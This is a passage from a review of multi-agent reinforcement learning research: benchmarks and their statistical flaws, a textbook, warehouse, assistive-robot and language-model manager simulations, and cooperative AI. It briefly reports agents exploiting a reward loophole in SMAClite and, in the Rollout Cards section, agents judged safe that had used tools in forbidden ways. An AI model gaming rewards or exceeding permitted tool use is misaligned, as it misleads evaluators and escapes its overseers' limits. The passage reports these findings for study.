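Other researchers still use this software. *Coordination Matters* (2026) takes its settings for three algorithms from EPyMARL and includes RWARE among its tests, and *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists RWARE among the field's common benchmarks. Researchers adopted the two environments more slowly than the code. In *How much can change in a year?* (2023), Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues reviewed 29 conference papers from 2022 and described both environments as underused. Most researchers still tested on StarCraft or the particle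 tasks.

### Problems with the StarCraft tasks

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) became the standard test for cooperative MARL. In each battle, every agent controls one unit against an enemy team. By 2021, the best algorithms won nearly every battle on most of the popular maps, according to *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022). SMAC's developers also found its scenarios so predictable that agents can win by memorising what to do at each time step (cited by Singh and colleagues).

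The enemy units in SMAC apparently follow one scripted order, to march to a certain point and attack anything they meet. SMAC's creators said that StarCraft's built-in AI controlled these units at the "very difficult" level. Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht (2023), in *SMAClite*, changed the difficulty level in three scenarios and found that the units behaved exactly the same, even after the AI player was removed.

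The three Edinburgh researchers discovered this while building SMAClite, an open-source copy of SMAC that runs without the commercial game. It uses about 100 MB of memory, compared with SMAC's 600 MB. Each step took 17% to 51% less time than in SMAC with an optional C++ component, but more time without that component.

Algorithms ranked largely the same in SMAC and SMAClite. The SMAClite paper calls the two challenges equivalent, which seems too strong. Agents trained in SMAClite improved in all six SMAC battles tested, but on MMM2 their return was only 6.70 in SMAC, compared with 24.63 in SMAClite.

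The 24.63 is suspicious because the intended maximum was 20. The agents had learned to kill the enemy's healer last, because they could earn more reward by damaging other enemies again after it healed them. The original SMAC subtracts reward when an enemy heals, but Michalski and colleagues left out this penalty because they thought it was a mistake. A high return can therefore mean that agents have found a loophole. The 2021 benchmark's main results for StarCraft are returns, although it also reports win rates.

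Later versions made the tasks less predictable. *SMACv2* (2022) generates new scenarios automatically. SMAC-Hard varies the opponent's strategy, according to *HLSMAC* (2025). *StarCraft+* (2025) has learning algorithms fight each other.

### Problems with the statistics

Gorsane and colleagues, most of them at the company InstaDeep, examined 75 papers on cooperative MARL. A third of the papers gave no estimate of uncertainty. Scores for QMIX on the same StarCraft map also varied widely between papers, even when they used the same version of the game and amount of training. Unreported details of the code or the evaluation must explain some of these differences.

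Gorsane and colleagues then reanalysed the results that SMAC's creators had published for 14 maps. Across all 14, QMIX outperformed VDN. When they selected six maps with a typical mix of difficulty, the two algorithms performed equally well and VDN learned faster. An author could therefore have reached the opposite conclusion by choosing those six maps after seeing the results.

The Edinburgh benchmark avoids some of these faults by reporting confidence intervals and covering several environments. But it has only five runs per task, which makes real differences hard to detect. In one StarCraft battle, VDN's return of 15.25 was "not significantly different" from the best return, 18.59. Some ties between simple and complex algorithms might disappear with more runs.

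Singh and colleagues found little improvement in the 2022 papers. A fifth didn't say how they combined results across runs, and fewer papers included independent learners for comparison. That is a serious omission because independent learners did well in the benchmark, so a complex method's extra parts may add nothing to its performance.

Faster simulators let researchers do more training runs. *JaxMARL* (2023) runs both the environment and the learning algorithm on a graphics processor. It completed 1,024 runs of QMIX on a particle task in 198 seconds, while PyMARL took 70 minutes for one. JaxMARL also includes SMAX, a simplified StarCraft-like game.

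A fast simulator isn't necessarily a good test, however. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (2026) argues that winning in SMAX depends mainly on controlling individual units well. *TABX* (2026), another fast simulator, found that agents learned in qualitatively different ways in the two games, even on matched scenarios.

### Which conclusions survived?

The 2021 ranking is now out of date. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 algorithms, most of them newer, on harder versions of the Edinburgh tasks and on others such as Overcooked. The team, led from the University of Piraeus, built its software on EPyMARL. Unlike the Edinburgh study, this one gave every algorithm the same number of training steps on each task.

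MAPPO and MAA2C were still among the most consistent algorithms, and COMA was still among the weakest. MAPPO no longer led in the warehouse. In a small warehouse with four robots, it scored 17.1, while the newer methods HAPPO, MAT-DEC and CDS scored 24 to 28. MAT-DEC's results varied widely between runs.

QMIX again earned almost nothing in the warehouse, this time with as much training as the others, so its earlier failures probably weren't caused by too few training steps. It also collected at most 6% of the food on the three largest foraging grids, where MAA2C collected 52% to 78%. But QPLEX, another value-decomposition method, averaged 11.7 in the small warehouse with four robots. Although its results varied a lot, they are evidence against the 2021 claim that all value-decomposition methods need frequent rewards.

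Three methods designed to improve exploration (EOI, EMC and MASER) had done very well in StarCraft or simulated football. Here they mostly did worse than the standard algorithms, even where rewards were rare and exploration should have helped. In the warehouse, EMC took an average of 19 days to train, compared with nine hours for MAA2C, and still received almost no reward with four robots. Papadopoulos and colleagues used each method's published or default settings instead of tuning it for the new tasks. They report that tuning made no significant difference in early tests, but methods designed for StarCraft may still have been at a disadvantage.

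The 2025 study included no independent learners, so it doesn't test the best-known result of the 2021 benchmark. That result still depends mainly on five runs per task in fairly small environments. It justifies including a simple independent learner in any comparison, but not expecting one to match the best current methods.

### The same problem with language-model agents

Albrecht returned to the reliability of evaluations in *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026), which examined 50 popular software repositories for training or testing agents built on language models. This is not Edinburgh work, since Charlie Masters was at the company DeepFlow, and Ziyuan Liu and Albrecht were at Nanyang Technological University.

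None of the 50 repositories gave the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs alongside the main score. How these runs are counted can change the result considerably. If an agent attempts ten tasks, solves six, fails two and crashes on two, its success rate is 60% if crashes count as failures and 75% if the software leaves them out. The audit also found 37 cases where two pieces of software would report different success rates, costs or times from equivalent evidence.

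In a separate test, Masters and colleagues rescored saved results from existing benchmarks, changing only the scoring rule. The largest change was 20.9 percentage points, on MLE-Bench, where agents enter data-science competitions. The same entries had a pass rate of 34.2% if they only had to beat the median competitor and 13.3% if they had to win a gold medal. This gap might not mislead a careful reader, because the two standards are openly different. The result on τ-bench, a test of agents that use software tools, is more worrying because two ways of grading the same actions differed by 16.9 points and reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On two simpler tests, of programming and science questions, the choice of rule changed scores by at most one point.

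As a remedy, they propose publishing a "rollout card" with each score. It contains the full record of what the agent did, the scoring rule, and a list of anything the score leaves out. Other researchers can then ask new questions without running the agents again. For example, Masters and colleagues re-examined 4,855 responses that an earlier safety test had classed as safe because of what the agent wrote. In 1,002 of them, the agent had also used a tool in a forbidden way. Researchers could still choose a flattering metric, but anyone with the record could recalculate the score using a different one.

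## What does the textbook teach, and who uses it?

The algorithms compared so far come from many separate papers, each with its own notation and assumptions. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) explains many of the main ones in one place. MIT Press published it, and all three authors gave Edinburgh as their affiliation. It grew partly out of a tutorial that Albrecht and Peter Stone taught in Melbourne in 2017. Readers need undergraduate mathematics and, for the code, some programming experience. Three of the eleven chapters teach the basics of reinforcement learning and deep learning.

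### From games to algorithms

The first half of the book treats a MARL problem as a combination of a game model and a *solution concept*, which defines what counts as a good outcome. The models range from a single table of rewards to the partially observable stochastic game. The solution concepts include Nash equilibrium, the highest total return (welfare) and the highest product of returns (fairness). If two agents can earn either 7 and 2 or 4 and 4, the first outcome has the higher total (9 against 8), but the second has the higher product (16 against 14).

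An algorithm can therefore succeed by one standard and fail by another. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect, so an algorithm that reliably finds it leaves both players with less than they would earn by cooperating.

The book also distinguishes between stronger and weaker kinds of convergence in learning. In *fictitious play*, one of the oldest learning rules, each agent counts the other's past actions and plays the best response to those frequencies. In the book's example, two such agents play Rock-Paper-Scissors. Both start with rock, play paper three times, and then switch to scissors because the other has played paper in three rounds out of four. The agents never settle on one action, and they don't randomise as the equilibrium requires, but the share of rounds in which they play each action approaches one third, which matches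 the equilibrium. Albrecht and colleagues count this as a weaker kind of convergence than learning the equilibrium policy itself.

After these chapters, a reader can state precisely what an algorithm is supposed to achieve and check whether a guarantee applies. The guarantees are quite limited. For example, WoLF-IGA is proven to converge to a Nash equilibrium only in games with two agents, two actions each and no sequence of states.

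### The deep learning half

The second half uses neural networks instead of tables of values. Most of the algorithms are in chapter 9, which is over 80 pages long. It covers independent learning, centralised critics, value decomposition, agent modelling, parameter sharing and training against populations of opponents. Its algorithms include two from the Edinburgh group, SEAC and Pareto Actor-Critic.

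The authors often use a small game to show why a method fails. In the climbing game, where the best outcome is worth 11, they trained three value-decomposition methods and printed the values that each one learned:

| Method | Estimated value of the best outcome | Reward for the outcome the agents chose |
|---|---|---|
| VDN | −8.84 | 5 |
| QMIX | −11.16 | 6 |
| QTRAN | 11.01 | 11 |

VDN and QMIX both fail because they restrict how the agents' individual values can combine. In addition to individual values, QTRAN learns an unrestricted value for every joint action. It trains the individual values so that their sum, plus a correction, equals the unrestricted value of the joint action the agents prefer. For every other joint action, the sum plus the correction must be at least that action's unrestricted value. Here the individual values for the best outcome add up to 9.65 and the correction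 is 1.36, for a total of 11.01. QTRAN works well in this game, which has nine joint actions, but learning a value for every joint action is much harder with many agents, and QTRAN only approximately satisfies these conditions during training.

The chapter ends with methods for training against a population. *Policy space response oracles* (PSRO) repeatedly finds an equilibrium among the policies it already has, then adds each agent's best response to the other's mixture. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, if one agent starts with only rock and the other with only paper, both populations contain all three actions by the fifth generation, and each agent plays them with equal probability. Building a population this way resembles generating practice partners for ad hoc teamwork, but PSRO with these settings looks for an equilibrium rather than preparing an agent to cooperate with strangers. If both agents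 start with "defect" in the Prisoner's Dilemma, PSRO stops immediately because neither has a better response to add.

### Level-based foraging, from tables to code

Level-based foraging is a running example in the book. Chapter 1 uses it to explain why train several agents instead of one central controller. With three robots and six actions each, a central controller has to choose among 216 joint actions at every step.

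Chapter 5 tests this on an 11-by-11 grid. Two level-1 agents start in the top corners, with a level-1 item and a level-2 item near the centre. Both algorithms use *Q-learning*, which keeps a table of estimated returns and corrects one entry after each step:

```
Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]
```

Here the learning rate α is 0.01. If every entry is still zero when an agent first collects an item worth 1/3, the entry for that action rises only to about 0.003.

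Central Q-learning keeps one table for the pair's joint actions, while independent Q-learning gives each agent a table for its own actions. The agents' positions and the two items allow roughly 58,600 states, so the central table has about 2.1 million entries and each independent learner's table has about 350,000. Over 50 training runs, independent learning was faster, but both methods eventually found the best plan, which takes 13 steps. In that plan, one agent walks straight to the level-2 item and waits, while the other collects the level-1 item on its way there.

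In chapter 6, each agent also models its partner. It counts C, how often its partner j has chosen each action in each state, and uses the frequencies to average over what the partner might do:

```
π̂_j(a_j | s) = C(s, a_j) / Σ_a′_j C(s, a′_j)

AV_i(s, a_i) = Σ_a_j π̂_j(a_j | s) Q_i(s, a_i, a_j)
```

Suppose the partner has tried to collect the item in eight of its ten visits to a state. If joining in is worth 0.3 when the partner collects and 0.1 when it doesn't, the average value (AV) of joining in is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.26. GPL makes a similar calculation with neural networks. In the book's test, agents that modelled their partners with counts like these learned the best plan after about 500,000 steps, compared with 600,000 for independent learning, even though each agent's table is as large as the one used in central learning. Albrecht and colleagues attribute the faster learning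 to less variable learning targets.

In chapter 9, each episode places two agents and three items at random on an 8-by-8 grid. There are nearly a billion possible placements, even before the levels vary, so tables are no longer practical and the authors train neural networks instead. QMIX learns faster and gets more reward than VDN or independent Q-learning. This result may not generalise, because QMIX and VDN did badly on larger foraging grids in the group's own benchmark.

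Chapter 10, on writing code, shows how to define the networks for independent deep Q-learning in PyTorch, a standard Python library, and how to let the agents share them. It also covers centralised critics, value decomposition and how to present results. Chapter 11 describes the foraging environment, which readers can download, and other test environments. The book's own code is meant mainly for reading, and EPyMARL is better suited to large comparisons. Lecturers can download and edit slides for the first nine chapters.

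### What it covers on agent modelling

The two main sections on agent modelling take up about 20 of the 336 pages before the appendix. They mostly cover predicting actions from past behaviour, and one part covers learned vectors similar to LIAM's. The index lists only one page for recursive reasoning, which is one of the seven methods in Albrecht and Stone's survey.

The most useful part for understanding HBA is a worked example of the *value of information*, which is what an agent gains by learning about its partner. Two agents, A and B, play ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each loses 1 per round if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, that agent loses nothing and the other loses 5. A believes that B either always cooperates or is "grim", meaning it cooperates until A defects and then defects in every later round.

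If A always cooperates, it scores −10 and learns nothing, because both types behave the same way. If A defects in the first round, it finds out which type B is. It then scores 0 against a constant cooperator, but −27 against a grim partner, after nine rounds of mutual defection. If A thinks the two types are equally likely, defecting at once averages −13.5, which is worse than always cooperating despite the information gained. Of these two plans, defecting is better only when A is more than about 63% sure that B always cooperates. An agent that explores at random would sooner or later defect anyway, and a grim partner would then defect for the rest of the game.

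### What it leaves out

Ad hoc teamwork, the subject of much of the group's research, has no section or index entry in the textbook. It appears in one sentence on page 111, as an example of *mixed-play*, in which agents use different learning algorithms. A footnote in chapter 1 explains that this is because the authors define MARL as learning policies for several agents, as opposed to training one agent among others that the designer can't control. GPL and BRDiv fall outside that definition.

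Nearly every algorithm in the book assumes that all agents learn in the same way, which is a problem in practice. For mixed-play, where agents use different learning algorithms, Albrecht and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Albrecht and Ramamoorthy that compared older algorithms in simple games and found no clear winner. They add that no such study existed for algorithms based on deep learning.

The contents and index also have no entry for language models or misuse. The only index entry for safety is "targeted optimality and safety", a technical term for agents that always earn at least what they could guarantee against any opponent. This guarantee protects only the agent's own reward, not other people. In the introduction, the self-driving car example includes a large penalty for collisions, but the automated trading example doesn't discuss market manipulation. These limits are reasonable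 for an introduction to algorithms, but anyone who plans to deploy such agents will need other sources.

In the preface, the authors list other topics they left out, including how agents learn to communicate and the use of evolutionary game theory. They also say they didn't try to keep up with every new algorithm.

The new book cites two earlier, broader textbooks for the wider field of multi-agent systems: Shoham and Leyton-Brown's *Multiagent Systems* (2008) and Wooldridge's *An Introduction to MultiAgent Systems* (2009). That field also studies how to design environments that encourage good behaviour, how information spreads among agents, and how norms and roles emerge. The new book covers only how agents can learn to choose good actions. Both earlier books appeared before researchers brought deep learning into MARL in the mid-2010s, so neither can replace the new book's second half.

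### How widely used is it?

The book was available free long before it was in print. The authors released a draft at two conferences in 2023, according to the University of Edinburgh's *New Textbook "Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning"*. Albrecht (2023) announced the finished text on 1 November 2023 in *Final Version of New Textbook Released*, and Schäfer (2024) announced the printed edition on 18 December 2024 in *Book Release*.

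The first printing of *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (MIT Press, 2024) has sold out and a Chinese translation is on sale, according to the book's website. Both are signs of demand, but the announcements don't include the number of copies. Free downloads could also make sales a poor measure of how many people read it.

The website carries praise from five well-known researchers, with a note that MIT Press solicited it. Four of them have some connection to the book. Stone, who calls it "the first complete reference" for the area, supervised Albrecht's postdoctoral work and taught the original tutorial with him. According to the preface, Michael Littman and Mykel Kochenderfer gave feedback, and Karl Tuyls announced the book in a conference talk. The preface mentions no such connection for Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. These opinions are informed but are not independent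 reviews, and Kochenderfer's statement that the book "will become the standard text" is a prediction.

Outside reviews are less informative. Ketmaneechairat's one-page review of the draft, titled *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (*Journal of Intelligent Computing*, 2023), mostly summarises the chapters and praises the list of references. A second journal printed what appears to be the same review that month, so the two count as one. The commercial summary service getAbstract rates the book 9 in an entry also titled *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which has no date or detailed assessment.

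Evidence from teaching is more direct, but it comes from the book's authors and their university. Herrmann and Abel based *Introduction to Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture for Edinburgh's 2025 reinforcement learning course, on the book and its slides. Neither wrote the book, so this is use by other teachers. They kept the foraging example and added a closing list of current challenges that includes safe reinforcement learning and its combination with language models. Albrecht himself taught a summer course from the book at a research institute in Barcelona.

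This evidence shows that the book is easy to obtain and that people teach from it, but not that it is widely used. Reading lists from universities with no connection to the authors would be much stronger evidence. Lecturers can report their courses through the website for a class list, which could eventually provide such evidence.

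## Do the methods work beyond small games?

The textbook's examples and most of the experiments described so far come from small games. Three projects have tried related methods on tasks closer to real work: picking orders in a warehouse, helping a person with a disability, and managing a team of people and AI systems. All three ran their tests in simulation.

| Task | Simulated | Real | Measured |
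|---|---|---|---|
| Picking orders | The warehouse, the vehicles and the pickers | The customer profiles behind the layouts | How fast the team picks items |
| Helping a person | The robot arm and the person | Nothing, although the arm copies a commercial model | Reward with familiar and unfamiliar partners |
| Managing a team | The human workers and the client | The language model that acts as manager | Goals met, rules kept, time taken and communication |

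### Picking orders in a warehouse

*Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Logistics with Robotic and Human Co-Workers* (Krnjaic, Steleac and colleagues, 2022) studies how to coordinate dozens of mobile robots and human pickers. The researchers worked at Edinburgh and at Dematic, which builds automated warehouses. The final version appeared at the robotics conference IROS in 2024.

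In one common warehouse arrangement, vehicles carry the items and pickers take them off the shelves. Whichever reaches a shelf first has to wait for the other. RWARE, an open-source simulated warehouse, has no pickers, and its robots choose every turn and step. In the research on vehicles and pickers, the agents choose destinations, which is closer to the decision a warehouse operator faces.

Learning where to send warehouse workers is hard because there are so many possible destinations. Suppose a warehouse has 1,000 shelf locations and 30 workers. A single controller that chose everyone's next location at once would face 1,000³⁰ combinations. Krnjaic and colleagues use a hierarchy in which a manager agent assigns each worker to a section of the warehouse and the worker chooses a location within it. If there are 20 sections of 50 locations, the manager compares 20 options for each worker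 and the worker compares 50. The manager and the workers train together to maximise one overall objective, such as the pick rate.

The researchers compared the learned policies with rules of thumb that the industry already uses. In "Follow Me", pickers and vehicles travel together. In "Pick, Don't Move", each picker stays in one area and serves the vehicles that come through. "Closest Task Assignment" gives each job to the nearest worker. The researchers say these rules take a lot of engineering to adapt to each warehouse because layouts, staffing and stock vary.

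The hierarchical algorithms needed less training experience than standard MARL algorithms and achieved higher overall pick rates than the industry rules across a range of layouts. They worked both in warehouses where pickers walk to the goods and in those where vehicles bring the goods to people. Dematic's involvement makes the layouts and rules more realistic than in most MARL papers, although the company has an interest in the result. The study reports no deployment in a working warehouse.

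Despite the title, the study didn't include any human co-workers. Krnjaic and colleagues say on their project page that pickers "could be human or robotic workers", but in the tests they were simulated agents with learned policies. These pickers had practised with the manager and the vehicles, so this was ordinary team training, not ad hoc teamwork. A person might take a break, stop to help a colleague or ignore an instruction that seems pointless. That would slow down both the trained team and a team following the industry rules, and the study can't show which would slow down more.

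### Helping a person with a disability

*Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a robot can cooperate with people it hasn't practised with. The first version simulates a robot arm beside a person. In its three tasks, the robot has to scratch an itch on the person's arm, wipe points along that arm in a bed bath, or help lift it back onto the bed. Most of the authors were at Edinburgh, but Albrecht was at DeepFlow.

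The simulated person is also an agent. It can move its right shoulder and elbow, and the simulator can give it tremors, weak joints or a limited range of motion. To create a population of partners, the researchers used MARL to train many robot-person pairs, then kept the policies that controlled the person. They trained a new robot with a random half of these partners and tested it with the other half.

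The 2025 population had 434 partners across the three tasks, with nine disability settings. The robot did about as well with the unseen half as with the half it had trained with. The test was easy, though, because partners came in groups of six or eight that shared a task, a training algorithm and a disability setting, so a random split almost always put others from each test partner's group in the training half.

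The tasks also required little coordination. In arm lifting, the person contributed little, so the result depended mainly on the robot. Bed bathing did produce some incompatible habits. Two teams that scored 122.6 and 118.5 with their own partners fell below 60 when they swapped partners. But there were few such groups, and a robot that practised with half the population would probably have met most of them.

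Even when teams had trained together, the best algorithm earned about 83% of the theoretical maximum reward in scratching, 36% in arm lifting and 11% in bed bathing. No robot could reach that maximum, because it assumes a perfect reward at every time step, but the low figure for bed bathing suggests that the task is still hard with a familiar partner.

### When partners have preferences

The version that Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) presented at the Reinforcement Learning Conference has a harder test. It adds feeding and tooth brushing, and gives each simulated person preferences about how the robot should move. The person prefers a certain range of speeds and a certain range of contact forces, and dislikes repeated unnecessary touches. For speed and force, the score is:

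```
score(x) = 1                            if x is within the preferred range
score(x) = exp( −(x − c)² / (2w²) )     otherwise
```

Here x is the robot's speed or force, c is the middle of the preferred range and w is half its width. The default speed range is 0.06 to 0.14 metres per second, so c is 0.10 and w is 0.04. A robot that moves at 0.12 scores 1, and one that moves at 0.18 scores about 0.14. The score drops from 1 to about 0.61 as soon as the robot leaves the range, so a small misjudgement can lose more than a third of the score.

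For each task, the researchers sampled 630 combinations of preferences and trained a partner for each. In the hardest test, the robot trained with only five partners and was then tested with the other 625. It performed worse with these unseen partners, though the paper shows the size of the loss only in graphs. The loss was smaller when the robot trained with more partners, or with partners sampled uniformly from the population.

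Hinckeldey and colleagues then separated the reward for meeting preferences from the reward for the task, and found that nearly all of the loss came from poor adaptation to new preferences. A robot that had practised with people who like slow, light contact could apparently still reach the right place on a new person's arm, but didn't move the way that person wanted.

The simulator gives these preferences to both agents as part of their observations, so the robot didn't have to infer them. The loss therefore shows that the robot couldn't act properly on preferences that differed from those in training, even when it was given them. A real patient might not be able to state a preferred force in newtons, so the robot would also have to infer it from a flinch or a complaint. Methods such as LIAM might help with that inference, but they wouldn't fix this failure by themselves.

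Hinckeldey and colleagues generated partners by varying their preferences, without any other explicit measure of diversity, and suggest that later work could try BRDiv. A method that looks for incompatible partners might reveal larger losses than random sampling.

### What the speed-up means

According to the 2026 abstract, Assistax runs up to 412 times faster than comparable simulators that use ordinary processors. This figure measures how quickly the simulator produces time steps when no agent is learning, not how well the robot cooperates.

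The speed-up for training is much smaller, at about 25 times. In the 2025 tests, a typical run of 30 million steps took about 20 minutes in Assistax, compared with 8.3 hours in Assistive Gym, the older simulator that inspired the tasks. The speed-up is smaller partly because a training run also has to update the agents' networks. Another reason is that the 2025 simulation-only test compared 512 parallel copies of Assistax with a single copy of Assistive Gym, while the training test ran Assistive Gym in several processes.

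A 25-fold speedup still matters for research on unfamiliar partners, because each partner must be trained. Training 630 partners one after another, with one such run each, would take almost nine days with Assistax and about 218 days with Assistive Gym.

Assistax is fast partly because it simplifies the physics. It replaces detailed shapes with boxes and capsules and ignores collisions that are unlikely to matter. It can't yet simulate cloth or liquids efficiently, which rules out dressing a patient. The simulated robot also receives exact information that a real one would have to estimate, such as the angles of the person's joints and the distance to the target. The researchers chose speed over accuracy so that other groups could run more experiments, and they acknowledge that this may make the results less realistic.

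### Managing people and language models

The warehouse manager used reinforcement learning to learn how to assign goals. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) proposed an office-work manager that uses a language model instead. All seven authors, including Albrecht, listed DeepFlow in London as their affiliation, so this is not Edinburgh work, but it builds on ideas he and others developed there.

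Suppose a client wants an updated quarterly report. The manager divides the job into tasks, such as collecting figures, writing a draft and adapting it for the client. It records which tasks depend on others, assigns each task to a person or an AI worker, and checks progress. If the adapted version fails a check, the manager has to decide whether to reassign the task, split it up or ask the client what went wrong.

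Masters and colleagues describe this as a partially observable stochastic game:

| Part of the game | In the workflow |
|---|---|
| Agents | The manager, and the human and AI workers |
| State | The tasks and their dependencies, the workers, their messages, the documents produced so far and the client's priorities |
| The manager's actions | Inspect a task, add or split tasks, assign a worker, send a message |
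| The manager's observations | The task list and messages, but not necessarily the client's priorities or the contents of documents |
| Rewards | For the manager, the client's goals minus penalties for broken rules; for a worker, perhaps only its own tasks |

Modelling the problem as a game connects it to earlier work. If workers behave in known ways, the manager can treat those behaviours as types and compute a best response, as HBA does. If workers learn, their behaviour changes over time, so the manager's problem is non-stationary. Workers may join or leave at any time, so the problem is also one of open ad hoc teamwork.

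The researchers built a simulator, MA-Gym, with 20 workflows, including marketing campaigns, contract negotiations and a university accreditation. They tested three managers based on OpenAI's GPT-5, with five runs per workflow. The Random manager used a randomly chosen type of action, and GPT-5 only filled in the details. The step-by-step manager reasoned about the situation before each action. The Assign-All manager read the plan once, gave every task to the most suitable worker and then took no further action.

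*Goal achievement* is the share of the available points that the team earns by finishing deliverables, with more points for important ones. For example, if three deliverables are worth 15, 10 and 5 points and the team finishes the first and the last, it scores 20/30, or about 0.67. *Constraint adherence* measures how well the team follows the workflow's rules. The score drops with each lapse and falls to zero if the team breaks a rule that must always hold.

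| Manager | Goal achievement | Constraint adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.135 | 0.432 |
| Step-by-step | 0.313 | 0.589 |
| Assign-All | 0.502 | 0.475 |

Assign-All, the manager that planned once, met more goals than the one that managed step by step. It was also faster in 16 of the 20 workflows, by as much as 82.9 simulated hours in the marketing campaign. The step-by-step manager took 46.9 hours on average, largely because later tasks had to wait for human workers to finish earlier ones. Masters and colleagues conclude that a manager's interventions can do harm. Assign-All was faster, but it followed rules less closely and communicated less with the client. The gap in rule-following was larger in workflows with many documents and audits, where the step-by-step manager scored 0.579 and Assign-All 0.419.

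These scores warrant some caution. Language models judged whether deliverables were complete. The goal score also seems to have a minimum above zero, since the Random manager earned 0.135 without completing any of the tasks in its plans. Results varied considerably around the averages.

The experiment measures how well GPT-5 manages a simulated team when it receives instructions and a list of actions. It doesn't test whether the game model helps, because none of the three managers estimated workers' types, learned a vector for each worker or computed a best response. The results are a baseline that a method based on agent modelling would have to beat.

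### Stronger models

GPT-5 is no longer among the strongest models, so its scores are not the limit of what language models can do now. The paper's comparison with an older model, GPT-4.1, gives some idea of what a better model changes. Under the step-by-step method, GPT-5 split tasks 217 times and sent 213 messages, while GPT-4.1 split tasks 15 times and sent 509 messages. GPT-5 met more goals, but the two scored about the same on rules, the client's preferences and communication.

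If that pattern continued, newer models would finish more of the work without necessarily getting better at following rules or consulting the client. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and developers have since trained models much more heavily for long tasks.

Later work by some of the same people addresses one of these weaknesses. *ARCANE* (2026), listed among the Autonomous Agents Research Group's publications, turns a client's preferences into a written list of weighted criteria that the client can read. An agent can then respond to changed priorities, such as a new preference for brevity over completeness, without retraining. The researchers tested it on challenging tasks that need several steps of reasoning and the use of tools, but they did not retest the three managers.

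### From simulated partners to real ones

The main weakness of all three projects is that they use programs in place of people. The simulated patient in Assistax learned its behaviour by training with a robot, so it acts in ways that make a robot's job easier. Its policy also stays the same throughout the test, whereas a real patient may be nervous at first, tire after ten minutes or learn to trust the robot over a month.

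Training directly with people would avoid this problem but would take far too long. At ten steps per second, 30 million steps would take one person almost 35 days without a break. Simulation is therefore hard to avoid, and the practical question is how much a robot can still learn from a short time with a real person.

In *From Autonomy to Alliance*, a 2026 viewpoint in *Science Robotics*, Sharmita Dey, Robert Riener, Strahinja Dosen and Albrecht argue that robots should keep learning with their partners. They think researchers too often design *robotic foundation models*, which are large general-purpose models for controlling robots, as if the robot worked alone. According to the abstract on the Autonomous Agents Research Group's list, they want these models to include prior knowledge of how interactions go, models of partners, policies built from reusable parts, adaptation to social norms,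 a memory that takes account of trust, and communication.

Nautilus' *How to Build a Trustworthy Robot* illustrates the proposal with Paro, a robot companion. Paro might learn that Sally, who is 96, gets anxious in the evenings and resists reminders unless they follow a favourite song. Unlike the preferences in Assistax, these facts don't come as a list of numbers, and they may change. The viewpoint proposes a research direction and is not evidence that a robot can do this.

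Physical robots bring further difficulties. In *JaxRobotarium*, Jain, Liu and colleagues (2025) object that established MARL platforms, including the StarCraft and particle tasks, have little relevance to robotics and offer no way to run policies on hardware. Their software, from the Georgia Institute of Technology, trains policies for teams in simulation and then runs them on real robots. These tests can reveal errors in the simulated physics, but not how people would respond.

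*Multi-Robot Open Adaptive Teaming Across Unseen Environments, Partners, and Scales* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) argues that robot teams in the real world must adapt to new surroundings, unknown partners and different team sizes at the same time. The warehouse study varied the layout but used pickers the researchers had trained. Assistax varied the partner but always paired one robot with one person. The Manager Agent tests come closest to combining all three, because the researchers didn't train GPT-5 on the workflows or the workers. However, the workers were simulated and the job involved no physical movement.

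HBA played against real people at the 2012 exhibition, but only in games with two or three actions. A comparable test of Assistax would pair a trained robot arm with people who had taken no part in its training and ask them to judge its speed and touch. In the warehouse, the test would run the learned manager and the industry rules on alternate shifts with the same staff and compare how many items are picked under each.

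## What does this work offer cooperative AI?

The robots in the warehouse and care tasks have roughly the same goals as their partners, but agents that act for different people or companies will often have different goals. *Cooperative AI* is the field that studies how such agents, and the people they act for, can find outcomes that leave them all better off.

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind, Oxford and the University of Waterloo set out the field's founding agenda. They distinguish cooperative AI from alignment, which aims to make an AI system do what its own user or developer intends. For example, if two companies' delivery robots meet in a narrow corridor, each may do exactly what its owner wants and still block the other. Cooperative AI deals with this problem between the two owners, which aligning each robot with its own owner doesn't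 solve.

The agenda names four capabilities that agents need. The table gives an example of each from driving, and compares it with the Edinburgh work.

| Capability | Example | Edinburgh work |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Predicting that a driver will cross several lanes | Most of the work on agent modelling and ad hoc teamwork |
| Communication | Warning the cars behind about debris | Messages in a few test tasks |
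| Commitment | Promising to keep moving if another car makes room | Almost nothing |
| Institutions | Setting a congestion charge | Almost nothing |

Understanding is sometimes enough for agents to cooperate. In one of the agenda's examples, a researcher prefers to work on a certain problem whatever a colleague does, and the colleague is happy with either of two problems as long as they work together. If the colleague doesn't know the researcher's preference, they may end up working on different problems. A learner that infers its partner's type, as HBA does, would suit this case well.

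The group has done much less on communication. LIAM's agents exchange messages in one task, but the textbook doesn't cover how agents learn to communicate. One exception is AXIS, a 2026 paper on the Autonomous Agents Research Group's publication list. AXIS uses a language model to query a simulator about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, then uses the results to explain the agent's behaviour to people. In ten driving scenarios, its explanations seemed at least 7.7% more correct than those of the comparison methods.

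### Do cooperative AI researchers use it?

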